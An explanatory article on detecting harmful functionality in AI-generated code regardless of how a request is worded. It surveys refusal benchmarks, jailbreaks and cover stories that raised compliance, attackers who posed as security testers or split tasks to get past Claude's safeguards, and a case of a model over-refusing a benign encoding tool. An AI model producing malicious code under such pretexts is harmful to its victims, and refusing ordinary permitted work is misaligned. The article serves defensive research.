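# Detecting harmful functionality in AI-generated code, however the request was worded

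## What it means to check the program instead of the request

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Companies now rely on them for much of their software. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Most requests are harmless, but a model that can write a backup tool can also write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

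Developers put safety checks around their models. These checks can screen requests and block alarming ones, but a user can reword a request in seconds. Checks can instead examine the program the model wrote and judge it by its inputs, outputs and behavior, so the result doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

### From a request to a program

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho et al., 2026) describes how such a model learns to program. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token in vast collections of code from the tokens before it, which teaches it syntax, structure and common coding patterns. The resulting base model continues the text it receives, so if it is given the first half of a function, it writes the second half. Developers then train it further on pairs of instructions and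 responses, such as an instruction to sort a list of strings by length and a function that does so. After this second stage, called instruction tuning, the model can turn a description into code.

The software around a model places the user's request in a template, where special markers separate the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the user's instruction and show where the response should begin. The model then writes the response token by token, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the request. The wording of a request can therefore change the program, or determine whether the user gets one at all. Request framing is the wording, stated purpose and claimed identity with which a user asks for code, such as "I test security for a hospital" or "for a school project".

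### Behaviour, text and purpose

Program behaviour means the outputs a program returns and the actions it performs, for each input. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines this formally. An action is, for example, a call to the operating system or a symbol written to a file. The trace tr_p(x) is the sequence of actions that program p performs on input x, and the behaviour of p is the function β_p that assigns to every input its trace. The definition also covers programs that never finish, which matters because a program can do damage and keep running. A rule for judging programs is behavioural if, whenever two programs p and q behave alike (β_p = β_q), it forbids both or permits both.

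Input-output analysis judges a program by how its outputs and actions depend on its inputs, and ignores both the program's text and the request. Since the request is not part of the program's behaviour, β_p, a pretext in the request would not affect a check based only on that behaviour.

A programmer can change a program's text without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming every variable, reordering independent steps or deliberately scrambling the code. The text can also reflect how the request was worded. A model asked for a backup tool may call a function "archive documents", and a model asked for ransomware may call the same function "lock victim files", so a check that reacts to names and comments is still reacting indirectly to the request.

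Purpose is a person's reason for wanting the program, and exactly the same code can serve several purposes.

There are two ways to investigate a program's behaviour. Static analysis examines the code without running it. It can cover branches that a test would never reach, but it has to infer what they would do. Dynamic analysis runs the program under observation, usually in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. It records what happened, but only for the inputs the tester tried. A guard can use either method to check an output before it is delivered or run, and then pass or block it. A monitor instead watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop it.

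### One program, two requests

A program might take two inputs, a folder and a location for storing a key. It encrypts each file in the folder so that only someone with the key can restore the contents, then deletes the originals and saves the key to the given location. One user asks for this program as an encrypted backup tool because they want no readable copies left on a shared computer. Another asks for it as a way to lock someone's files for ransom.

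Real ransomware follows almost the same steps. In *DEFEAT*, Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 ransomware families. In the usual routine they describe, the program opens a file, reads it, writes the encrypted content to memory or to a new file, and overwrites or deletes the original. In their log of one variant, InfinityCrypt, the operations on the original and on the encrypted copy each look ordinary alone, but together they show a readable file being replaced by an unreadable one.

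Even the full sequence does not prove an attack. MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who encrypt files and then withhold access to the decryption key. Encryption harms the files' owner only when the owner loses access to that key. The catalogue also lists ShrinkLocker, ransomware that encrypts files with BitLocker, a legitimate disk-encryption application. In the example, the backup user stores the key on a drive in a desk drawer, and the extortionist stores it out of the victim's reach. Both run the same program, and only an input and the ownership of the files in the folder differ.

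Some detectors avoid the difficulty by looking for other signs. *ranDecepter* (2025), a system for stopping ransomware as it runs, raised no false alarm on 45 common applications, several of which encrypt or delete files, because none of them left a ransom note or created files with extensions known from ransomware. Checking for these signs is a sensible way to recognise finished ransomware on a victim's machine, but the example program writes no note either, and an extortionist can send the demand by email.

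### Four places for a check

A check can examine the request, the finished output, both together, or the model's internal activations. Many checks are classifiers, which are models trained to label their input as allowed or disallowed.

A check on the request, or input classifier, reads the user's words. It would pass the request for a backup tool and block the request for a ransom tool, but it would also pass an extortionist's request for a backup tool. Cautious settings can also block harmless requests, as a case in *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. A model was asked for a Python program that encodes a file and displays an interface requiring a password. With a general reminder not to write malicious code, it called the request benign and wrote the program. Given principles distilled from examples of malicious and benign requests, it refused the same request on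 the grounds that encoding plus a password suggested concealment and that the user had offered no context. Guo and colleagues treat the refusal as the improvement, but the request would describe many privacy tools just as well, and a user could have invented the missing context.

An output-only classifier reads only the response, so if both users receive the same program, it must return the same verdict for both. An extortionist's pretext can't mislead it, but it also can't use an open admission of extortion as evidence. Such a classifier can also fail when the response uses disguised wording. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that attackers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which can make an answer unintelligible to anyone without the request. This is harder to do with code, because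 a computer runs the program without the request, so the program it finally runs has to contain real instructions. However, a user can ask for an encoded version and decode it before running it.

An exchange classifier judges the response together with the request. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, it first assesses the prompt alone, then evaluates each batch of tokens in context as the model writes the response. It would reject the ransom request at once. With the backup request, it could detect a mismatch, such as a backup tool that cannot restore anything or that sends its key to a stranger's server. If the program matches the story, the classifier has little basis for flagging it. Context helps the classifier recognise disguised harm, but also makes it more likely to pass harmful code that comes with a good cover story.

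The fourth position is inside the model. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes the probability of harm as σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied these probes only to the user's input, while the Anthropic probes also follow the response.

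A probe's result on the example is hard to predict because the activations over the encryption code depend on both the code and the request before it. The same lines can therefore produce different activations after different requests. A probe might detect that the model represents the program as ransomware despite the friendly wording, or it might detect the friendly wording. Kramár and colleagues chose this domain partly because it is difficult. Harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones and also share some features with everyday coding requests.

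Of the four, only the output-only check is independent of request framing by construction, and only if names and comments in the code do not affect its result. Fully checking the program means examining only the output and judging it by how the code behaves.

Three figures describe how well such a check works: recall, the share of harmful items it catches; the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags; and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. When harm is rare, a check can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision. Suppose that 10 programs in 10,000 are harmful, and that a check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 harmful programs and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 8%. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) reports a similar false positive rate, about 1–2%,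 for a trained ransomware detector on ordinary work that involved no encryption. The false positives came mainly from tasks that touch many files quickly, such as archiving with tar or synchronising folders with rsync.

### Malicious code and insecure code

Discussions of "code security" often confuse malicious code, which does harm when it works as designed, with insecure code, which has flaws that somebody else can exploit, whatever its author intended. The backup tool would be insecure if it left its key in a file that every user of the computer could read. The ransom tool is malicious even if it has no flaws.

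*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious coding requests and finds that the literature regularly conflates malicious code with insecure code. It also notes that tests for malice record whether the model refuses a prompt, while tests for insecurity start from an innocent prompt and audit the resulting code. BlueCodeAgent is divided the same way. To detect malware, it checks the user's instruction, and it analyzes code only for known types of vulnerability. In that analysis, a language model first reads the code for a flaw. If it reports one, the system writes a test, runs it in a sandbox and uses the result to confirm or withdraw the finding.

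The more developed methods for examining code were largely built to find mistakes. Checking a program for malice, however the request was worded, means applying them to code that may contain no mistakes, so a vulnerability scanner could pass well-made ransomware without a warning. Misleading requests are much less of a problem with insecure code, because nobody needs to disguise a request to get an accidental bug.

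### Why judge the program, and what stands in the way

An attacker can add a pretext to a request in one sentence without changing the code. Changing what the code does is harder, because the attacker needs that behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues build their ransomware detector on this point. They assume an attacker who controls the order and nature of every file operation, but whose program must still read the original file, write an encrypted version, and delete or overwrite the original. Ransomware that skipped those steps would give the victim no reason to pay. An attacker therefore cannot evade a check for such steps by rewording the request.

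However, finding out what a program does is hard. It may behave well in every test and cause harm only on an input nobody thought of or after a certain date. Amer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever perform a harmful action.

The other obstacle would remain even if the program's behaviour were fully known. A complete and correct description of the example program would list the files it reads, the encrypted copies it writes, the originals it deletes and where it puts the key, but it would describe the backup tool and the ransom tool equally well. Much software is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Some research on harmful coding requests excludes such cases. For example, *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) discarded dual-use prompts when assembling its 509 test requests, in order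 to study how models respond to clearly harmful ones. A check on the program cannot exclude these cases, because the backup tool and the ransom tool are the same file.

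## How the wording of a request changes what models write

Most research on harmful coding requests measures how often models refuse them. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public prompt sets released between July 2023 and October 2025. The sets suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how someone asks, and often has little to do with the program it would write.

### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

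The prompt sets range in size from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some teams wrote their prompts by hand, some had a language model generate them, and some started from malicious code on GitHub. Most prompts request a program in words, in a single message. Others supply malicious code with a piece missing, spread the request over a conversation, or address an agent, which is a model that can run commands and edit files on its own. Some prompts name the malware they request, some add a jailbreak (text intended to bypass a model's safety training), and some sound like ordinary work.

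Refusal rates depend on these choices. Models refused nearly all the plain prompts in AdvBench, the oldest set, but only 129 of its 520 prompts ask for code, and many of the others concern fraud, weapons or disinformation. CIRCLE's prompts ask a chatbot's built-in code runner to use up a machine's processor, memory or disk. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests in that set, and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. The prompts in the two sets differ too much for these rates to show that the models of 2023 were safer than GPT-4.1. Young and Moody decided against pooling the rates because an average across such prompts would be meaningless.

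Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may decline and then supply most of the code, or agree and return something useless. The usual way to show that such labels are reliable is to have several people label the same responses and report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the agreement observed between raters and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If raters agree on 90% of responses but also label 90% of all responses "complied", chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and κ is only about 0.44. None of the thirteen sets reports this statistic, or a similar one, for its refusal labels. MalwareBench, one of the thirteen, did compare automated judges with experts on 300 responses. GPT-4o matched the experts' labels about 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 67%, so a difference of a few points between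 two models they judge means little.

Comparisons within a single test are safer, because the models and the judge stay the same. Young and Moody cite one from their own unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models. It pairs requests for harmful explanations with requests for the matching code. For example, one request asks how a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) works, and the other asks for a working keylogger in Python. The models refused nearly all the requests for explanations but complied considerably more often with the requests for code. The gap in refusal rates ran from 4.5 percentage points for one model to 71.8 for another. Outsiders can't yet check the prompts, so the exact figures, and perhaps the pattern itself, are somewhat uncertain.

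### Naming a program, describing it or pasting it in

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench*, the first benchmark to measure how well models resist requests for malicious code. They gathered 392 GitHub repositories related to malware, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, and turned the summaries into 182 requests. Eighty of these contained a giveaway word, such as "virus" or "attack", while the other 102 described only what the code should do. A prompt might, for example, describe sending a network enough traffic to use up its bandwidth without calling this a flood attack. Another 100 prompts combined a jailbreak with one of these plain descriptions. The last 191 gave the model real malicious code to complete or translate into another programming language.

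The team put all 473 prompts to 11 models, which refused 28.71% of them overall.

| Type of request | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Described in words, with a giveaway word | 80 | 60.80% |
| Described in words, without one | 102 | 28.43% |
| Described in words, with a jailbreak | 100 | 36.18% |
| **All requests in words** | **282** | **40.36%** |
| Completing existing malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
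| Translating existing malicious code | 91 | 7.29% |
| **All requests with existing code** | **191** | **11.52%** |

Chen, Ning and colleagues found that refusals fell by more than half when requests lacked words that gave away a malicious purpose. However, they sorted their requests by vocabulary instead of writing each one both ways, so part of the drop may come from differences in the programs requested. MalwareBench offers a cleaner comparison because it rewrites each of 320 malicious requirements with eleven jailbreak methods. According to Young and Moody, the average refusal rate over 29 models fell from 60.93% to 39.92%. In RMCBench, jailbreaks were less effective than plain descriptions, possibly because a jailbreak is itself conspicuous.

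More surprisingly, the models also usually complied when the prompt contained an existing malicious program, even though the code was better evidence of what it did than any description could be. RedCode, a benchmark that also runs the resulting code, found the opposite pattern. Its agents rejected risky instructions less often when they were written in ordinary language than when they were written as code. The form of a request clearly matters, but the direction of its effect is too inconsistent to base a rule on.

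The 11 models RMCBench tested in 2024 are now old. They refused about 43% of its 182 jailbreak-free requests. In 2025, JAWS-Bench gave the same requests to seven models working as coding agents. Young and Moody report that the agents accepted 61% on average, so they refused roughly 39%. The two setups differ, and JAWS-Bench found that putting a model in an agent makes attacks about 1.6 times as successful. That could hide some progress, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

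Results are also mixed in tests of more recent models, which cover hacking tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused in 3 of 50 runs, GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first stage, never in 114 runs at the second, and 78% of the time at the third.

*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find vulnerabilities, found that blocking varied widely by provider. Provider blocks interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5, but none of 276 runs with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Seven of the 42 interrupted Opus 5 runs triggered the vulnerability anyway. Defenders also routinely look for vulnerabilities, so a block in this test is weak evidence that the resulting code would have been harmful.

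### Requests with a cover story

*Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs* (Çetin, Birinci and colleagues, EICC cybersecurity conference, 2025) tested cover stories more directly. The study compared direct prompts, which mostly asked for malicious material by name, with elaborate prompts, which set the request in a plausible situation and avoided incriminating terms. Some direct prompts also mentioned training or research, so the separation isn't perfect. The prompts asked for phishing emails, phishing websites and keyloggers. In August 2024 the team sent each prompt ten times to six systems: Gemini and GPT-4o, each through its website and through its API (the interface for programmers), and two models that users can run themselves, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Two reviewers assessed the 2,220 responses, and other experts settled disagreements.

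The table gives the share of requests that each system fulfilled, first for direct and then for elaborate prompts.

| System | Phishing email | Phishing website | Keylogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, API | 14% → 97% | 61% → 17% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini, website | 57% → 100% | 67% → 100% | 62% → 54% |
| GPT-4o, API | 71% → 100% | 63% → 100% | 55% → 98% |
| GPT-4o, website | 79% → 100% | 83% → 100% | 85% → 100% |
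| Llama 3 70B | 86% → 87% | 86% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% → 100% | 93% → 100% | 98% → 100% |
| All six | 68% → 97% | 75% → 86% | 67% → 75% |

Models usually complied more often when the request included a cover story, and Gemini's API wrote phishing emails almost only when given one. But the same API built phishing websites much less often when the request was elaborate, which would not happen if it filtered only for incriminating words. Its compliance rate of zero for keyloggers may not mean that it recognized the requests as harmful, because it sometimes returned only an error. Llama and Mixtral complied so often with direct requests that a pretext could raise their rates only slightly.

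The study also looked at what the systems wrote, which the cover story predicted poorly. Elaborate requests, which sounded more innocent, produced more phishing pages than direct requests, but the pages were worse. Reviewers rated 28% of the pages from elaborate requests as high quality, meaning almost ready to use, compared with 48% of those from direct requests. Keyloggers recorded keystrokes about equally often either way. Code for connecting to an attacker's server appeared in 2% of the keyloggers from direct requests and 18% of those from elaborate requests, but a single prompt could explain this difference. The 18% consists of exactly ten responses from each of four systems, as would happen if one of the five elaborate prompts, each run ten times, called for such a connection.

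When accessed through its API, GPT-4o fulfilled 49 of 50 elaborate keylogger requests, even though it attached an ethical or legal warning to 48 of the 50 responses.

Wording can decide whether a model writes a harmful program at all, but it seems to matter much less for harmless tasks. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) compared neutral requests for code with requests that used psychological tactics, including coercive pressure. The tactics measurably affected the code on one set of programming problems. On another, pressure led to longer programs without necessarily changing the solution. The study advises developers who want correct code to prioritize choosing a model over wording the request.

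### When the request is innocent

In all these tests someone wants a harmful program, and a sharp enough reader might detect that from the request. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024 in which a ChatGPT user had no harmful intent. The user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform. The platform offers no official interface for trading by program, but scammers had posted documentation for a fake one on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the private key of the user's wallet to the scammers' address. The script had errors, so the user went through several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before it ran. Within 30 minutes of that run, the user had lost about $2,500.

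To find out whether this was an isolated incident, Chen, Saba and colleagues built an automatic audit. They started with 28,570 pages that were still readable from two industry databases of scam sites. A language model reads the text of a page and writes a programming task that could plausibly use such a service. A second model writes code for the task. The audit then extracts every web address from the code, submits it to three detection services, and counts the program as malicious if any of them flags an address. Three of the researchers then check that the prompts behind the flagged programs are ones a developer might really send.

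The audit produced more than 265,000 prompts. In response, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 put a malicious address in 4.24% of their programs on average. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% across pairings of prompt-writing and code-writing models. Since every task came from a scam site, ordinary developers would encounter such code less often.

The team then selected 1,377 prompts that had misled all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, writing malicious code for 12.9% of the prompts, followed by GPT-5 at 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.3%. The other four ranged from 43.4% to 47.3%, with DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 the worst. This was a deliberate stress test, so the figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

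About a quarter of the prompts, 342, mentioned a scam address or domain, so in principle a check on the request could have caught them. But on the other 1,035 prompts, which mentioned neither, the models still produced malicious code between 13.8% and 48.8% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead came mainly from its content filter, which blocked 40% of the prompts. Among the programs each model completed, 22.3% of Gemini's and 24.7% of GPT-5's were malicious, a difference that was not statistically significant. The filter kept some scam addresses from reaching users, but it did so by blocking hundreds of requests that three reviewers had considered normal.

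Three safety classifiers missed most malicious code even when they checked the code itself rather than the request. Chen, Saba and colleagues used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit to run one of them, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, on both the prompts and the code. It blocked none of the prompts, which is arguably correct, but it detected only 0% to 0.7% of the malicious code, depending on which model had written it. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 291 of 3,452 malicious outputs (8.4%), and OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none.

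These are general-purpose classifiers, and a line that sends data to a scammer's server looks like a line that sends data to any other server. The difference is who controls the address, which can't be determined from the request or the code. In another trial, the team let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address for safety. Its rate of malicious code fell from 50% to 29%, which is a real improvement but still a high rate.

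The researchers recommend extracting the addresses from finished code and looking them up in the detection services before the user sees anything. They knew of no production model that did so. A lookup would score almost perfectly on their benchmark, but only because they used the same services to decide which programs were malicious. In practice it would miss scams that nobody has reported yet. The audit found 62 domains that were missing from a major blocklist until its maintainers added them. The lookup would still catch scams already on record, and it takes few resources to run.

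### Claimed roles in real attacks

Attackers outside the laboratory use cover stories too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company considers sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators got the campaign started by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing, a claim that real security testers make truthfully every day. The group's sustained attack activity, rather than its cover story, eventually led to its detection.

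Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user in China posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector and got help with the specification for an anti-torpedo weapon and with parts of the software that would aim and time it. In another, a group in northern Yemen concealed what its guidance software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, and the group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

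Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for the software needed for such surveillance. This software included a browser extension that was presented as a prayer-time utility but collected people's identities from social networks. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

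Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can only describe users it caught. The cases therefore show that false roles and hidden purposes sometimes work, but not how often. The disguise can also be simple. A user who produced propaganda for Russia in the Central African Republic had Claude help design a system for scoring staff members' articles. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the user relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

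## What makes a program harmful

The relabelled scoring system did the same thing under either name. A check that ignores such labels needs its own definition of harm, and one definition won't cover every case. Some programs do harm wherever they run. Many others do harm only in certain circumstances, such as a program that encrypts files when the person running it doesn't own them. Others behave harmlessly but contain offensive text.

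### Behaviour, circumstances and text

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to release one, so a tester who sees a program spread this way can judge it harmful without knowing who asked for it or why. The same is mostly true of a program that erases every disk it can reach, although a company disposing of old computers may want something similar.

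Few types of malware can be defined only by what the program does. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted harmful coding requests into 26 subcategories. They define a worm only by how it spreads and the fact that it slows systems down. But they define spyware as monitoring a user secretly, a botnet as a network of devices that attackers control without the owners' knowledge, and a rootkit as giving unauthorised access. A tester can't tell what the owner knows or has authorised by running the program. Their taxonomy also includes biased code, which is easier to test for because a tester can change one input, such as a person's sex, and compare the results.

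Google's *Malware* policy for Android apps sets a numerical threshold for one type of malware, the hostile downloader. An app that isn't harmful itself may count as one if at least 5% of the apps it downloads are harmful, over at least 500 observed downloads. This rule depends only on behaviour, but it requires a record of past downloads, which newly generated code doesn't have.

Even a complete record of behaviour would not show whether many other programs are harmful. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, commits its members to outlaw, among other acts, damaging, deleting or altering computer data, but only when someone does so intentionally and "without right". Deleting data from a stranger's server can therefore be an offence even when the same deletion would be routine maintenance on one's own.

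Text that has no effect on what a program does can also be harmful. *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) describes code as having two channels, the instructions that a machine executes and the names and comments that people read. The Linux kernel, for example, had a function called d_genocide() until version 6.19, when its developers renamed it because the name broke their guidelines on inclusive terminology.

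To test how models handle such text, Tan and colleagues took two standard sets of programming tasks and added an instruction to each task to rename a function's first parameter to one of five extremely offensive words. On one set, GPT-5.4-mini's code passed the functional tests 95% of the time, but only 21% of its responses were both correct and free of the offensive word. When the team had the model write a short safety review and a short review of the task before coding, that share rose to 90%, and the code was as reliable as before. The method worked poorly for CodeGemma, a much smaller model, which often responded with prose and no code. Its success rate on the same tasks fell from 28% to 4%.

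A slur used as a parameter name doesn't affect a program's behaviour, so no test of the program's outputs would reveal it. A simple word search of the code would, however the user had phrased the request. Circumstances can still matter, since a filter that removes slurs from a forum may need a list of them. If a program prints a slur, the word is an output and therefore part of the program's behaviour.

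### The capability-intent gap

Programs whose harm depends on circumstances are the main difficulty for a check that ignores the request. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the capability-intent gap, the difference between what an operation makes possible and the purpose it serves in a given program. In their example, a command that starts another program can run a routine build script or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

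Backup tools and ransomware are one such pair, and they usually treat the original files differently. According to *Peeler* (2021), a paper on a ransomware detector, encryption and compression tools work on a limited number of files and leave the originals intact, whereas ransomware repeats the same operations on a massive scale. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) compares ransomware with ordinary file operations in the archive program 7-Zip and finds them distinguishable on closer inspection, but warns that ransomware could evolve to mimic harmless programs. Harmless programs can also look like ransomware, as the backup tool in the opening example does.

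Disk encryption is even harder to tell apart from ransomware. The detector in *RAPPER* (2020) recognises it by comparing a running program's activity with that of a known disk-encryption tool, and lets the program continue if the two match closely. According to the study, some ransomware, such as Mamba, uses disk-encryption software to encrypt victims' disks, so a match doesn't rule out an attack.

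In December 2025, an attack locked staff at Romania's national water agency out of about 1,000 computer systems. Martin's *Romanian national water agency hit by BitLocker ransomware attack* reports the authorities' initial assessment that the attackers had used BitLocker, the same Windows program that ShrinkLocker uses. As in the opening example, the harm depended on who held the key. A check can sometimes determine this from the code, for instance when a program sends its only copy of the key to a fixed address, but not when the user supplies the destination as the program runs.

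Remote-support software and covert remote-access tools both let someone operate a computer from elsewhere. Google defines a backdoor as code that allows "unwanted" remote-controlled operations, so whether a program qualifies depends on what the device's owner wants. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' definition of a remote access trojan includes a more visible sign, disguise as a useful program. A support tool, by contrast, might ask permission before each session and show that someone is connected. But these signs can be misleading, because a company may reasonably install a tool on its own servers that connects without asking anyone, and a fraudster can talk a victim into installing a legitimate support tool and approving the session.

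Parental-control apps can read messages and track a phone's location. So can stalkerware, which people use to monitor a partner or someone else they know. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental-control apps from the Google Play Store with 20 that users must "sideload", or install from outside the store.

| | Play Store apps | Sideloaded apps |
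|---|---|---|
| Disguised their name | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Average number of permissions requested | 34.9 | 44.4 |
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 11.8 | 21 |
| Had no features specific to parental control, such as time limits | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The disguised apps used names such as "Settings" or "WiFi Service". Twelve of the sideloaded apps also advertised that they could monitor dating apps, which have a minimum age of 18. This suggests that parents were not the only intended customers.

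Concealment is therefore a useful sign, but the Play Store forbids it, so the contrast partly reflects which apps the store accepts. Maier and colleagues also checked the apps against a public list, used by women's shelters, of internet addresses associated with stalkerware. Eight of the 20 sideloaded apps matched, but so did Life360, a family-tracking app with more than 100 million downloads from the Play Store. A match may reflect how people have misused an app as much as how it works.

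A tracking app can be harmful even if the person being monitored knows about it. Drawing on interviews with domestic-abuse support groups, Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues at Google (2024) report in *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* that victims often know about the app but are too afraid to remove it, and that abusers may tell them about it as part of the abuse. They conclude that the critical difference between stalkerware and legitimate tracking is consent, or a legal framework that permits the tracking. The app's code doesn't show whether the person consented or whether such a framework applies.

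Load-testing tools and denial-of-service programs both send a server more traffic than it normally receives, one to find out how much it can handle and the other to make it unusable. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Budapest Convention states that security testing authorised by the system's owner is not an offence, even if it seriously hinders the system. A program that secretly recruits other people's devices or forges the source of its traffic would look suspicious, but a plain traffic generator that takes an address as input would not, even though its user could point it at any server.

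A developer can sometimes bring such outside facts into the program. For example, a load tester could start only after it finds an agreed code on the target server, which normally only someone who controls the server could put there. A check could then look for that safeguard in the program.

### A change of sign

In the four pairs, what makes a program harmful lies mostly outside the code, but it can also be inside the code and easy to miss. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a drug-discovery system could be turned to harmful ends. Such a system proposes molecules and scores them, normally lowering the score for predicted toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review that recounts the experiment, the researchers changed the scoring so that toxicity raised the score instead. In less than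 six hours, the system proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily a user could redirect the search, but not whether the new candidates would be as toxic as predicted.

Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work "wasn’t any different from something we had done before". A monitor that watched only for suspicious operations would have found little, since such a program calculates scores and produces a list of molecules whether it is looking for drugs or chemical weapons. Judging the output requires knowing what the molecules do, so input-output analysis can require expertise in the program's subject as well as in software.

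### The limit on judging the program alone

The capability-intent gap puts a lower bound on the errors of any check that examines only the program. Suppose that many users receive exactly the same program text p, and that a proportion q of them want it for harmful ends. The check sees the same text every time, so it can't treat these users differently except by chance. Let r be the probability that it blocks p. It makes a mistake when it passes p to a harmful user or blocks p for a harmless one, so its error rate is:

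error = (1 − r)q + r(1 − q)

For a fixed q, the error rate is linear in r, so its minimum is at r = 0 or r = 1. Always passing the program (r = 0) gives an error rate of q, and always blocking it (r = 1) gives 1 − q. Therefore, no check that examines only p can have an error rate below min(q, 1 − q).

Suppose 2% of the requests for a program come from harmful users (q = 0.02). Over 10,000 requests, passing the program would help 200 harmful users, and blocking it would turn away 9,800 harmless ones. A more capable model or a more thorough sandbox wouldn't change these numbers, because they depend on who requests the program.

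The bound is low when almost everyone wants a program for the same kind of purpose. For example, q is close to 1 for a worm and close to 0 for a program that sorts a list. The bound is highest, at 50%, when harmful and harmless users are equally common. Visible signs such as concealment lower the average of min(q, 1 − q) across all programs because they separate the programs into groups whose users have more similar purposes.

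Counting errors treats both mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. If helping one harmful user is as bad as turning away c harmless ones, blocking is the better choice when cq > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + c). At q = 0.02, c would have to exceed 49. That might be reasonable for a program that could shut down a hospital, but it would be hard to defend for a script that could at worst annoy someone. Nobody knows q exactly, and it varies with the setting. The same load tester probably attracts a different mix of users inside a software company than on a forum for hackers.

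### Where rules draw the line

Written rules combine features of the program with facts about its users. Anthropic published its cybersecurity rules in July 2026. It trains the safety classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Stated reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, disk wipers, worms, stalkerware, denial of service | Helps attackers far more than defenders; may be openly criminal or cause severe harm | Block |
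| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Could do great harm, but security professionals do it every day | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Tends to serve defence more than attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
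| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing malware | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

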